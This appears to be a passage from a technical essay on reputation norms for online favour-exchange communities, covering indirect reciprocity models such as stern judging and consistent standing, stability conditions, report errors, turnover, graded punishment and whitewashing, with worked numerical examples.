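| Simple standing | 10 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 10 | −10 |

Image scoring fails because the same number would have to be both above and below 1. Generous Scoring makes both entries exactly 1, so members are indifferent between helping and refusing.

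Simple standing and stern judging can both remain stable, and Glynatsi and colleagues show that errors raise the benefit they need to do so by the same amount. Stern judging is therefore not stable under a wider range of conditions than simple standing. It probably does better in evolutionary simulations because deviating from it reduces a player's payoff more. Averaged over all 15 alternative action rules, the payoff gap between those who follow the norm and those who don't is wider under stern judging.

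The L7 norm, also called staying, tolerates the most error. Under L7, a provider's label stays the same after a request from a bad member, whether the provider helps or refuses. A bad label then lasts longer, because serving another bad member doesn't clear it, so members have a stronger reason to protect a good label.

### The secondary sixteen

Besides the leading eight, another sixteen fully cooperative norms pass the test if b is greater than 2c. These secondary sixteen have the same rules as the leading eight for how good members should behave, but a different rule for how a bad member makes amends. Under the secondary sixteen, a bad provider should *refuse* a good requester, and gets a good label for doing so.

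Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, derive the stricter condition. Suppose Ben, in good standing, refuses a good requester. He saves c but gets a bad label, and so loses on average one benefit, b, before he next acts as a provider. Under the leading eight, he must then help someone to recover, as he would have done anyway, so he gains by refusing only if c is greater than b. Under the secondary sixteen, he recovers by refusing again and saves c a second time, so b must be greater than 2c to deter him.

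With b = 10 and c = 1, either condition holds easily. Even so, it would be hard to explain to members of a hospitality exchange that they must atone for turning away one guest by turning away another. The secondary sixteen are more useful as a warning that stability alone is a weak reason to adopt a norm.

Many sites use more than two labels. Murase, Kim and Baek checked more than 33 billion norms with three labels and found about two million that remained stable and cooperative for every ratio of b to c they tried between 1.1 and 10. All of these norms punish members who refuse good requesters and let those members recover, but they otherwise allow more variation than norms with two labels. Under some, a provider's label changes after a justified refusal. Under others, a bad member recovers only in stages, so a designer can include a period of probation.

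### The case for simply counting

Some economists think that standing is the wrong foundation altogether. To judge whether Ana was right to refuse Ben, Carla has to know whether Ben deserved it. That depends on whom Ben had refused, and whether *they* deserved it, and so on without end. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, argue that many societies are unlikely to have such information. They agree that image scoring gives no firm reason to discriminate. Their alternative is a record that depends only on a member's own past actions, combined with what they call a tolerant trigger strategy:

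1. A newcomer's record starts at 0.
2. Every defection adds 1 to it, whoever the partner was. Cooperation normally leaves it unchanged, but sometimes adds 1 by mistake.
3. A record is good as long as it is below a threshold, K.
4. Two partners cooperate if both their records are good. Otherwise both defect.

If the threshold K is too low, accidents eventually give every long-standing member a bad record. If it is too high, members with clean records can defect for a long time before their records turn bad.

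Whether the strategy works depends on the game. Clark and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners decide at once whether to cooperate. They scale the payoffs so that each partner gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l. They prove that a tolerant trigger strategy can be a strict equilibrium only if

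g < l/(1 + l).

We can explain the formula by considering two members with opposite temptations. Here s is the share of members with good records, and we assume that members stay a long time and errors are rare.

The first is someone whose next defection will take them to the threshold. They can expect s/(1 − s) more cooperative exchanges, worth 1 each, before they meet a partner with a bad record. If the total is more than l, they will cooperate even with a bad partner to protect their own record, and the punishment breaks down. So s must stay below l/(1 + l).

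A newcomer with a clean record, by contrast, is so far from the threshold that they may leave before reaching it, and avoiding one more mark is worth only about s to them. They therefore cooperate with good partners only if g is less than s. Both requirements can hold only if g is below l/(1 + l).

Language partners who prepare for a weekly session might meet the condition. Preparing wastes the whole evening if the other partner hasn't prepared, while skipping preparation saves only an hour if the other partner has. If g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, the limit is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, and the strategy works.

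The donation game never meets this condition. If two members each decide whether to do the other a favour, defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so g and l both equal c/(b − c). With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, both are 1/9, while l/(1 + l) is 1/10. Other values don't help, because l/(1 + l) is always less than l, which equals g. Ana faced the same difficulty with Ben. The favour costs her the same whether the requester is good or bad, so protecting her record cannot be worth more than that cost when the requester is good and less when the requester is bad.

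Clark and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the donation game, which they call a knife-edge case that hides the difference between g < l and g > l. Their objection is fair for theories of cooperation in general. But when someone answers a stranger's tax question, the effort doesn't depend on what the stranger does, and a simple count gives members no strict reason to follow the norm.

Simple counts lose a lot of potential cooperation even where they work. In the language example, at most 71 percent of members can have good records in the long run. Because partners meet at random, both have good records in at most about half of all sessions. Under the standing rule, rare errors reduce cooperation very little.

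Simple records must also be protected from tampering by members. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, considers members who can erase entries about themselves, as some restaurants do when they bribe customers to remove bad reviews on Yelp. He proves that members who stay long enough will almost never cooperate, because they can always delete a bad entry and keep their current record.

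### What a platform can record

The endless regress is a serious objection in a village but much less so on a website. When Ana refuses Ben, the platform doesn't need to reconstruct his history, because his current label sums it up. The platform needs to store only one label per member. It can look up the two labels, find the row in the assessment rule that matches them and Ana's action, and update her label.

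For each exchange, the platform needs to keep:

- the requester's label as the provider saw it when the request arrived
- the provider's own label at that moment, if the norm depends on it
- whether the provider served or refused, according to the requester's report
- whether the provider saw the request at all.

The platform should judge a refusal by the label the refuser saw, even if that label is later corrected. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, who has a bad label, and a moderator later finds on appeal that the label was a mistake. If the platform then rechecked Ana's refusal against Ben's corrected label, it would punish her for following the rules.

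Question-and-answer sites can record when members help but not when they refuse. A question on a public page may have 500 readers, and none of them has refused in any useful sense. A hospitality request, by contrast, goes to a particular host, who accepts it, declines it or lets it lapse. A norm that judges refusals would therefore work on a question-and-answer site only if the site sent each question to particular members.

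A platform can also change the *requester's* label after an exchange. Murase and Hilbe examined all 524,800 norms that do this, counting norms that differ only in which label is called good as one. They found 2,944 that are stable and fully cooperative. In the most practical variant, a member with a bad label regains a good one after being refused help, because the refusal counts as their punishment.

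This clears up mistakes faster, because an innocent member with a bad label recovers in their next exchange, whether as provider or requester. It also weakens the deterrent, because half the time a refuser's next exchange is as a provider, and they recover without being turned away. The expected loss is therefore b/2 instead of b, so cooperation requires b > 2c. Murase and Hilbe consistently find that norms that correct errors quickly need a larger benefit to be stable. Where favours take little effort, as on an advice site, a designer can use the more forgiving version.

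Their list also includes a norm under which refusing a bad requester is not justified. A good provider who meets a bad requester gets a bad label whether they serve or refuse, but refusing clears the requester's label. Members still refuse, since serving would cost them c and gain them nothing. So a norm only needs to ensure that members don't gain by serving a bad member. Letting Ana keep her good label when she refuses a bad requester is a fairer way to do that, and members are more likely to accept it.

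### Judging others by the rule one follows

The leading eight look like a rather arbitrary collection, and Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, looked for a common principle behind successful norms. They let the new label depend on both partners' labels and both partners' actions, which gives 1,048,576 norms, and tested them all on three kinds of two-person game:

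- In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the partner does. The donation game belongs here.
- In a snowdrift game, it is best to cooperate if the partner won't. Two moderators may each hope that the other will clear the spam, but either would rather do it than leave it there.
- In a stag hunt, it is best to do whatever the partner does, as when two people plan an event that needs both of them.

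With error rates of 2 percent, 1,024 norms were both highly stable and highly cooperative, which clearly separated them from the rest. Under all of them, good members help good members and refuse bad ones. The assessment rule also matches the action rule, so members get a good label if they do what the action rule prescribes and a bad label if they don't, provided that their partner is following the rule too.

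Stern judging and consistent standing are the only consistent norms among the leading eight. Simple standing is inconsistent because members are supposed to refuse bad requesters but get a good label even if they help them. In a stag hunt, this leniency allows members who cooperate with everyone to enter the population.

Stern judging has its own weakness in some snowdrift games. It requires two bad members who meet to defect against each other. A member can do better by cooperating, because in those games cooperating with a defector twice yields more than one round of mutual defection followed by one of mutual cooperation. Consistent standing avoids the problem by requiring bad members to cooperate with everyone until they have recovered. Peña and colleagues call this strategy the contrite discriminator. They prove that, as errors become very rare, the fully cooperative norms that are stable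 in all three kinds of game are exactly those that pair this strategy with a consistent assessment rule. Consistent standing is the only one of the leading eight that does so.

One of the consistent strategies found in the search tells bad members to defect against everybody and gives them a good label for doing so. Peña and colleagues compare it to honour cultures, where people restore their standing by retaliating rather than apologising. In the donation game, the strategy fails when b is less than 2c, the same limit that applies to the secondary sixteen.

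Designers should decide how much weight to give consistency based on what members do together. The stability scores are a simple average over the three kinds of game, a mixture no real community has. All of the leading eight are stable throughout the prisoner's dilemmas, so an advice site where people only answer each other's questions can still choose simple standing. Consistent standing is the safer choice for a hospitality exchange whose members also run events and moderate forums under the same label. However, it requires the platform to consider the provider's own label, because taking in a bad guest makes a good host bad and a bad host good.

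## Checking that no member gains by refusing

Stern judging and consistent standing are stable in a model whose members never leave and value later favours as much as today's. On a real site, people leave, prefer help now to help later, and sometimes get a bad label by mistake. Any of these can make refusing worthwhile, so a designer should test a norm against the community's own figures for them before launching it.

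Zhang and colleagues provide a way to do this in four steps:

1. Write down how labels change.
2. Find the share of members who have each label in the long run.
3. Work out what each label is worth to the member who has it.
4. Test whether a provider could gain by breaking the norm once.

The steps are easiest to follow under stern judging with the earlier example values: a benefit b of 10, a cost c of 1, a discount factor β of 0.8, a turnover rate α of 0.1 and a report error ε of 0.2.

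### How many members have a bad label

In the basic version of the model, a provider gets a good label if the requester's report matches the action the rule required, and a bad label otherwise. One report in five is wrong, so a provider who follows the rule has an 80 percent chance of a good label, and a provider who breaks it has a 20 percent chance.

Now suppose everyone follows the norm. A member has a bad label next period only if they stay in the community and the report about them is wrong:

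share with a bad label = (1 − α) × ε = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The other 82 percent are the 72 percent who stayed and had a correct report, plus the 10 percent who have just joined and start with a good label.

A member's previous label doesn't appear in this calculation, so the shares settle within one period. If a software fault gave every member a bad label tonight, only 18 percent would have one after the next period, provided everyone kept following the norm. The share is also 18 percent under every action rule in this framework, because a member's label depends only on whether they seem to have complied.

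The 18 percent have done nothing wrong, because when the norm works nobody breaks it and every bad label comes from a mistaken report. A designer who objects to this can reduce mistakes or soften the penalty, but softening the penalty weakens the threat.

### What a label is worth

Under stern judging, providers serve requesters with a good label and refuse the rest. A member with a good label gains 10 when they make a request and loses 1 whenever a good requester comes to them, which happens 82 percent of the time, so they average 9.18 per period. A member with a bad label gives the same help but receives none, so they average −0.82.

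The value of a label also includes what happens afterwards. Whatever label a member has now, they have an 80 percent chance of a good one next period if they follow the norm. The weight on next period's payoff is β(1 − α) = 0.72, so the two values satisfy

V(good) = 9.18 + 0.72 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(bad)]

V(bad) = −0.82 + 0.72 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(bad)].

The solution is a value of about 27.64 for a good label and 17.64 for a bad one. The expressions in brackets are identical, so the difference between the values, or the label gap, is the difference in this period's payoffs, which is 10. With two labels, this gap is always a one-period difference in this framework, because one correctly reported act of compliance restores a good label.

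### Testing a single refusal

Ana now receives a request from Carla, who has a good label. Under the norm, she should serve Carla. Her choice doesn't affect what she gets for her own request this period, so we leave that out of the comparison.

| | Cost now | Chance of a good label next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana serves Carla | 1 | 80% | −1 + 0.72 × 25.64 = 17.46 |
| Ana refuses Carla | 0 | 20% | 0.72 × 19.64 = 14.14 |

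Ana does better by serving, with 3.32 to spare. The same comparison with symbols gives the sustainability condition for two labels:

β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) × [V(good) − V(bad)] ≥ c.

The right-hand side is what a provider saves by refusing. The left-hand side is what refusing costs them later, and each factor in it has a separate meaning:

- β is there because the penalty comes next period and not today.
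- 1 − α is the chance that the provider is still a member when it comes.
- 1 − 2ε is how much serving improves the chance of a good label. Here it is 80 percent minus 20 percent, or 0.6. If half of all reports were wrong, it would be zero, and labels would say nothing about conduct.
- V(good) − V(bad) is the label gap.

The first three factors multiply to 0.432. A good label must therefore be worth at least 2.31 times the cost of a favour.

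Ana must also be willing to follow the norm when it requires her to refuse. If Ben has a bad label and asks her for help, serving him would lower her payoff by 1 and reduce her chance of a good label, so she has no reason to do it. In general, a norm that gives providers enough reason to serve good requesters also gives them enough reason to refuse when required, so the designer only has to check the cases where the norm requires effort.

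So far Ana has considered only one refusal, but she might have a cleverer plan, such as serving only when her own label is bad. Zhang and colleagues prove that the designer can ignore such plans, because if Ana can't gain from any single breach, she can't gain from a series of them either.

To see why, suppose a plan with many breaches left Ana better off than following the norm. Discounting makes the distant future almost worthless to her, so some plan with a limited number of breaches would also leave her better off. After the last breach in that plan, she follows the norm for good. If a single breach never makes her better off, she can drop that last one and be no worse off. The same argument then removes the breach before it, and so on until none remain, so the plan can't have been better than following the norm.

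The proof assumes a population so large that one member's behaviour doesn't change the share of bad labels. This is harmless for a community of several thousand, and in a community of twenty, personal grudges would probably sustain cooperation anyway.

### The four candidates with two labels

Two labels allow 16 action rules, but only four can be the best choice. Under any good norm, all providers should serve requesters with a good label, whatever the provider's own label. This increases the amount of help and makes a good label more valuable. Under the secondary sixteen norms, by contrast, bad providers should refuse good requesters. At the illustrative values, providers following such a norm would answer only 67 percent of requests, and the norm would fail once a favour cost more than 2.62.

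The remaining question is who should refuse requesters with a bad label. If nobody does, the label gap is zero and the norm fails. The table lists the other possibilities, along with the norm of always refusing. The mildest one has no usual name, so we call it the "mild norm". In the table, x is the share of members with a bad label, here 0.18.

| Norm | Who refuses bad requesters | Label gap | Requests answered | Highest cost it can bear |
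|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild norm | Only providers with a bad label | x(b − c) | 97% | 0.72 |
| Consistent standing | Only providers with a good label | b − x(b − c) | 85% | 3.84 |
| Stern judging | Everyone | b | 82% | 4.32 |
| Always refuse | Everyone, and good requesters too | 0 | 0% | Any |

The share of requests answered is also the share of the possible gain, b − c, that the average member receives.

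Stern judging and consistent standing are included here because both meet this framework's requirement that a provider get a good label exactly when they follow the action rule.

The cost limits follow from putting each label gap into the condition. With k for β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε), the highest ratio of c to b is

- kx/(1 + kx) for the mild norm
- k(1 − x)/(1 − kx) for consistent standing
- k for stern judging.

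A designer who knows the cost can pick the most generous norm that holds. That is the mild norm up to a cost of 0.72, consistent standing from 0.72 to 3.84, and stern judging from 3.84 to 4.32. Above 4.32, only always refusing holds. At the illustrative cost of 1, the mild norm fails because its label gap is 0.18 × 9 = 1.62, which makes the threat worth 0.70, less than the cost. Consistent standing is the best of the four at that cost and gives the average member 7.67 per period, compared with 7.38 under stern judging.

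### Why generous norms bear lower costs

Each time a member serves a requester with a bad label, the community gains 9, but a bad label becomes less unpleasant. Under stern judging, a member with a bad label gets no help. Under consistent standing, that member still gets help when the request reaches another member with a bad label, which happens 18 percent of the time. Consistent standing recovers a little of the lost deterrence because members with bad labels have to serve everyone. At a cost of 1, the label gap is 8.38 under consistent standing, so the provider's later loss from refusing is 3.62, down from 4.32 under stern judging.

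Under the mild norm, a good provider has to serve Ben even though his label is bad, and only a provider whose label is also bad may turn him away. Ben therefore gets help 82 percent of the time. He also saves some effort as a provider, because he may refuse other requesters with bad labels.

The mild norm depends on mistaken reports, because only providers with a bad label punish, and without such reports no provider would have one. If the error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent, the highest cost of a favour that the norm can sustain falls from 0.72 to 0.28. That limit never rises above about 0.75, whatever the error rate. The mild norm is not among the leading eight because those norms have to work when errors are rare. I would recommend it only where favours cost almost nothing, and there a community may not need labels.

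Generosity has the same drawback here as the quick recovery from errors that Murase and Hilbe studied, although generous norms only make errors less harmful and don't correct them faster.

### Limits on any norm in the framework

Zhang and colleagues also give two bounds that don't require choosing a norm first. Cooperation is certainly possible if

c/b ≤ β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε),

because stern judging then holds. In that case the best norm delivers at least 1 − (1 − α)ε of the possible gain, which is 82 percent here. Cooperation is certainly impossible if

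c/b > β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) / [1 − β(1 − α)(2 − 3ε)].

A designer should be careful with the second formula. At the illustrative values the denominator is 1 − 0.72 × 1.4, which is slightly below zero, so the right-hand side is about −54. Taken literally, the formula would make cooperation impossible at every cost, although stern judging plainly works at a cost of 1. The formula comes from dividing an inequality by that denominator, which is only allowed when it is positive. The inequality before the division says that cooperation is impossible if

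β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) × (b + c) / [1 − β(1 − α)(1 − ε)] < c.

At these values the left-hand side is 1.02 × (b + c), which is always more than c. The bound therefore rules out nothing.

It is this loose because it imagines an extreme penalty. A member with the best label would receive b every period without working, and a member with the worst label would work every period and receive nothing. This would last until a mistaken report left both with the worst label. At a cost of 1, the penalty would be 11.2 for a provider deciding whether to refuse, compared with 4.32 under stern judging. No norm could impose such a penalty, since somebody has to do the work that the best-labelled members benefit from.

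With one report in five wrong, the bound rules anything out only when the weight on next period's payoff, β(1 − α), is below 0.5. If β were 0.3, that weight would be 0.27, stern judging would hold up to a cost of 1.62, and cooperation would be impossible above 2.60. Whether cooperation is possible at costs between 1.62 and 2.60 would remain open.

In this framework with two labels, the limit is exactly β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε). Any norm that sustains cooperation at higher costs needs either more labels, which allow longer punishments, or a different way of updating them.

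### How impatience, turnover and errors end cooperation

The product β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) goes to zero if β falls to 0, α rises to 1 or ε rises to one half, and cooperation then ends however small the cost is. If members are very patient, hardly ever leave and are almost always judged correctly, two labels are enough to get arbitrarily close to the full gain.

Real communities fall in between, so the table shows how far each condition can worsen before stern judging fails, with the other two held at their illustrative values.

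| Cost of a favour (benefit 10) | Lowest discount factor | Highest turnover per period | Highest report error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 79% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 37.5% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 17% | 22% |

Cooperation can withstand a lot when the cost of a favour is low, but at a cost of 4, a modest rise in any of the three would end it.

The three conditions differ in how much warning there is before the norm fails. As members become less patient, the norm works exactly as before and then fails without warning, because the discount factor doesn't affect how many requests go unanswered under a given norm.

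Turnover is a worse problem, because an operator who tracks only the share of answered requests would see improvement until cooperation collapses. Newcomers start with a good label, so more of them means fewer bad labels. At a cost of 3, if turnover rises from 10 to 37.5 percent, the share of requests answered under stern judging rises from 82 to 87.5 percent. Just beyond that point the share drops to zero, because too many members expect to leave before they are penalized. Zhang and colleagues found the same two opposing effects in their numerical results, with the benefit larger while cooperation lasted.

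Report errors do give a warning, because they add to the number of bad labels and members notice more refusals long before the norm fails. They also weaken the threat of a bad label, since a provider who refuses is more likely to escape one. Under stern judging, cutting the error rate from 20 to 5 percent raises the share of requests answered from 82 to 95.5 percent, and raises the highest cost of answering at which the norm still holds from 4.32 to 6.48. Of the three conditions, the error rate is usually the one an operator can do most about.

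### A second derivation, with three kinds of error

The stability test by Glynatsi and colleagues gives an independent check. Their model leaves out discounting and turnover, and each member is either the provider or the requester in a round, whereas Zhang and colleagues let everyone be both in every period. But the label gap under stern judging is b in both models. The label gap under consistent standing also has the same form in both, b − x(b − c), if the only errors are mistakes in assigning labels.

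Their condition for stern judging separates three kinds of error:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε_DC)(1 − μ_e)(1 − 2μ)].

Here μ is the chance that the platform assigns the opposite of the correct label. The second, μ_e, is the chance that a provider who intends to help does not, for example because a host falls ill the day before a visit. The third, ε_DC, is the chance that a refusal is mistaken for help, perhaps because the provider lied about it.

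Under stern judging, the report error in Zhang and colleagues' model has the same effect as μ, because a wrong report always produces the wrong label. If the other two errors are zero and μ is 0.2, b/c must be above 1.67, compared with 2.31 in the first model. Multiplying 2.31 by 0.72, the weight on next period's payoff, gives about 1.67, so impatience and turnover account for the whole difference.

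The two results can be combined. If stern judging is used in a community with all three kinds of error, providers have enough reason to serve when

c ≤ b × β(1 − α) × (1 − 2μ)(1 − μ_e)(1 − ε_DC).

A 10 percent chance of a wrong label lowers the highest bearable cost by 20 percent, while the same chance of a failed favour or a disguised refusal lowers it by only 10 percent. Wrong labels have twice the effect because they can both take a good label from someone who helped and give one to someone who refused.

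To check the formula, Glynatsi and colleagues also calculated the payoff of each of the 15 alternative action rules directly, for a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.8, and the results matched. At that high cost, stern judging fails once the label error reaches 10 percent or either of the other errors reaches 20 percent, even with no errors of any other kind.

The two tests give different results only when the cost is exactly at the limit, because Zhang and colleagues require only a sustainable norm and Glynatsi and colleagues require a strict equilibrium. No operator will know the cost that precisely, so a norm should pass with the cost well within the limit.

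### Two-label norms that the search leaves out

Zhang and colleagues assume that doing as told always earns a good label and doing anything else earns a bad one. This assumption excludes all of the leading eight norms except stern judging and consistent standing.

The same four steps work for the other six norms. The main change is that the share of bad labels, x, now depends on the norm. Under simple standing, a provider can get a bad label only after a request from a good member, so x = 0.18 × (1 − x), which gives about 15 percent.

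At the illustrative values, the results are as follows.

| Norm | Members with a bad label | Requests answered | Highest cost it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 18.0% | 85.2% | 3.84 |
| Standing | 15.6% | 86.8% | 4.01 |
| Stern judging | 18.0% | 82.0% | 4.32 |
| Simple standing | 15.3% | 84.7% | 4.32 |
| Staying | 17.6% | 82.4% | 4.95 |

Standing answers more requests than consistent standing and tolerates a higher cost of helping. Simple standing answers more requests than stern judging and tolerates at least as high a cost. Mistaken reports do less harm under standing and simple standing because a good provider who refuses a bad requester keeps a good label even if the refusal is misreported.

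Staying brings the largest loss because a bad label lasts into the next period about 18 percent of the time, even if its owner behaves well. This persistence raises the label gap from 10 to 11.45.

The advantage of staying depends on the kind of error. If the platform sometimes assigns the wrong label at random, even when the label should have stayed the same, staying leaves more members with a bad label than stern judging does. With a label error of 20 percent and no turnover or discounting, the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues give 23 percent of members a bad label under staying and 20 percent under stern judging. Staying would still sustain cooperation at a higher cost, up to 6.97 compared with 6 under stern judging.

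These figures measure only whether a member gains by breaking the norm, not how much the member loses, and the size of that loss was the main argument for stern judging over simple standing.

### An example: a hospitality exchange

Suppose members of a hospitality exchange travel about once a year and receive about one request a year, so a period is a year. A free stay saves a guest 50 euros, after allowing for the inconvenience, and hosting costs 20 euros in time and laundry. Members value a stay next year 90 percent as much as a stay now, 30 percent of members leave each year, and one report in ten is wrong. These figures are invented, but an operator could estimate them from records or a survey.

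The share of members with a bad label is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent. The product β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504.

| Norm | Label gap | Later loss from refusing | Does it hold at a cost of 20? | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild norm | 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 | 1.1 | No | – |
| Consistent standing | 50 − 2.1 = 47.9 | 24.1 | Yes | 93.5% |
| Stern judging | 50 | 25.2 | Yes | 93% |

Both of the stricter norms hold, with little difference between them. But if the exchange becomes popular with people who join for a single trip, and half the members leave each year, the product falls to 0.36 and the loss under stern judging falls to 18. That is less than the 20 a host saves by refusing, so the norm fails. Stern judging holds only if turnover is no more than about 44 percent a year.

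The operator can't make people stay, but can improve the reports, perhaps by sending guests a reminder. If that halves the error rate to 5 percent, the product rises to 0.405. A member who refuses then loses 20.25 under stern judging, which just holds, and 19.95 under consistent standing, which just fails. Choosing stern judging barely reduces cooperation, because only 2.5 percent of members have a bad label and members answer about 97.5 percent of requests under either norm. When reports are accurate, generosity to members with a bad label adds very little, so the operator may as well choose the norm with the larger margin.

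A margin of a quarter of a euro is too small to rely on, because the model gives every host the same cost and real hosts differ. Under the original figures, stern judging deters any host whose cost is below 25.20 from refusing. If some hosts have a small flat and a cost of 30, they will refuse everyone and live with a bad label. Members with a good label will then sometimes meet one of these hosts and get no help, so a good label is worth less to everyone else too. If a tenth of hosts are like this, the label gap falls to 45 and the loss from refusing to 22.7, and the others keep hosting. If more than about a fifth are, the loss falls below the ordinary hosts' cost of 20, and they have no reason to continue either. The operator should therefore look at the spread of costs as well as the average.

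The assumption that everyone asks once and hosts once per period also obscures a loophole. With two labels, a member's label under stern judging depends only on how they handled their latest request. Suppose a host in Osaka receives four requests a year and travels every June. She can refuse three guests, accept the one who asks in May, and travel with a good label. In the model she can't do this, because she makes a request in every period. An exchange whose members can plan their trips should require more than one good act to clear a bad label.

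## Setting the punishment and the treatment of newcomers

In the example community, a provider who refuses a good requester under stern judging saves 1 now and can expect to lose 4.32 later, so the threat is more than four times as strong as it needs to be. In practice, the punishment falls on honest members because of mistaken reports. Zhang and colleagues note that an excessive punishment would do no harm if reports were always right, since nobody would receive it. They conclude that when reports can be wrong, a punishment should be just strong enough to make refusing unprofitable.

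A designer can weaken the punishment by applying it only some of the time. The designer can also add reputation labels and choose how far a member falls after a report that, as a provider, they did not do what the norm required.

### Punishing only some breaches

Suppose a good member who is reported for a breach loses the good label only with probability q, and otherwise keeps it. Under stern judging, the later loss from refusing becomes

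4.32q / [1 − 0.144(1 − q)].

The numerator is the old loss times the chance of punishment. The denominator raises the result slightly, because a good label now lasts longer and so is worth more. The table gives the smallest q that still deters a provider, for three costs of a favour.

| Cost of a favour | Chance of losing the good label after a reported breach | Members with a bad label | Requests answered |
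|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 4.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 66% | 12.7% | 87% |
| 4 | 91% | 16.7% | 83% |

Under stern judging with certain punishment, members answer 82 percent of requests at all three levels of how much a favour demands of the helper. When favours demand little, punishing only some of the time recovers most of the help lost under this norm. When they demand a lot, it recovers little, because even certain punishment is barely a strong enough threat.

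These values of q leave no margin, and a real operator would want one. At a cost of 1, raising q to 30 percent increases the later loss to 1.44, and 94 percent of requests are still answered. A bigger problem is explaining the lottery. A host who loses her good label over a false report will be unhappy to learn that four others with the same report kept theirs.

### More labels and smaller drops

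Extra labels can achieve much the same leniency without a lottery. Suppose members have labels from 0 to 3. A report of compliance raises the label by one, up to 3, and a reported breach lowers it by a fixed drop, though never below 0. Zhang and colleagues compare this to credit ratings and car insurance. If everyone refuses requesters at label 0 and serves all the others, the example values give these results:

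| Drop after a reported breach | Members at label 0 | Requests answered | Highest cost the norm can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 99% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 94% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 18% | 82% | 4.32 |

With a drop of 1, a member at the top who refuses somebody slips to label 2, where everyone still serves them, so they risk almost nothing. With a drop of 2, one reported breach has no immediate effect, but another in either of the next two periods takes the member to 0. This threat is just enough to deter a provider whose cost is 1. A drop of 3 is the full punishment and works exactly like a system with two labels here.

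For each drop, Zhang and colleagues looked for the best of the 65,536 action rules possible with four labels, instead of fixing one in advance. They too found that the best drop rises from 1 to 2 to 3 as the cost of serving grows, until no drop can sustain cooperation. Under a fixed rule that treats higher labels better, a larger drop always deters more and always reduces the average payoff. When the designer can also change the rule, neither relationship always holds.

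They also prove that adding labels never makes the best available norm worse, since a designer can always treat the two highest labels alike. But a designer can easily misuse the extra labels by lengthening the punishment without rewarding members as they recover. Suppose there are three labels, any breach sends a member to the bottom, and providers serve only members at the top, so a member needs two good reports to recover. A top member who refuses to serve loses 6.81, compared with 4.32 under stern judging. A bottom member who refuses loses only 2.49, because serving earns a label that still brings no help next period. The norm therefore fails above a cost of 2.49, well before stern judging does, and providers following it answer only 69 percent of requests.

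Penalties that expire after a set time can stop deterring bad behavior. Wolitzky describes a lending model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see only a borrower's last few periods. A borrower whose last default is about to disappear from the record has as much to lose as one with a clean record, so lenders lend to them. This removes the last period of punishment, which in turn removes the one before it, and so on until none is left. Cooperation returns if lenders learn whether a default occurred during the window but not when. An operator whose penalties expire should probably show providers the label without its dates.

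### Letting the platform decide when to punish

Patience cannot remove the loss under a fixed norm. Even if members of the example community valued the future as much as the present and never left, stern judging with punishment by chance would need at least

(c/b) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1 × 0.2/0.6, or about 3.3 percent

of members to have a bad label. With fewer, refusing would pay.

Xiao and van der Schaar avoid this floor by letting the instructions depend on history as well as on current ratings. Their platform rates each member good or bad and announces a plan at the start of every period. Under the generous plan, everybody serves everybody. Under the discriminating plan, good members serve only good members, while bad members serve everybody. Under a third plan, for periods when all members have the same rating, nobody serves anybody.

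To choose between the generous plan and discrimination, the platform tracks two numbers, the future payoffs it has in effect promised to good members and to bad members. While these are high enough, it announces the generous plan, even if several members have bad ratings. A generous period gives members slightly more than the long-run target, which lowers the payoffs still promised. Once the numbers fall past a threshold, the platform announces a period of discrimination. The calculation takes only two linear equations per period, and the platform doesn't need to store the full history.

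Punishment then happens only as often as deterrence requires, and more patient members need less of it. As patience grows, the average payoff approaches b − c. Xiao and van der Schaar show that using history alone is not enough to achieve this. A platform that can only switch between serving everyone and serving no one always falls short, because its punishments destroy payoffs. The discriminating plan moves some of the payoff from bad members to good ones.

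They compared this with the best fixed rules for a platform of five members, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and one report in ten wrong. The best rule reached 69 percent of the maximum at a discount factor of 0.7 and never exceeded 72 percent, however patient the members were. A large community should expect to gain less from abandoning fixed rules. At the same benefit, cost and error rate, its members would answer about 96 percent of requests under stern judging with punishment by chance, if they were very patient and never left.

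The conditions in their proof also become stricter as the community grows. With those values and ten members, a good member who complies must keep the good rating at least 96.4 percent of the time. With 10,000 members, the figure is above 99.99 percent. Since one report in ten is wrong, a member could then lose the good rating for only about one reported breach in 3,000. So small a risk would deter only members more patient than any real website can count on, and the model has no turnover. The design suits a small, stable group better than a large site.

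### Escaping a bad label

All these punishments depend on Ben keeping his account. If he can open a new one and start with a good label, he can refuse Ana, discard the account and ask Carla for help as a newcomer. Wolitzky states more generally that an established member's prospects can never fall below those of a new entrant.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test. Members see their new label at the end of a period and may then pay a cost to rejoin with the newcomers' label. A norm is whitewash-proof if, for every label,

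V(newcomer's label) − V(current label) ≤ cost of a new identity.

They also give a cost that is sufficient under every norm in their framework:

(b + c) / [1 − β(1 − α)(1 − ε)] = 11/0.424, or about 26.

The figure comes from the same extreme penalty as their bound on when cooperation is impossible, and few norms come near it. Under stern judging with two labels, a good label is worth 10 more than a bad one, so a new identity needs to cost only 10. That still equals what a member gains from one favour, and opening an account on most sites costs far less.

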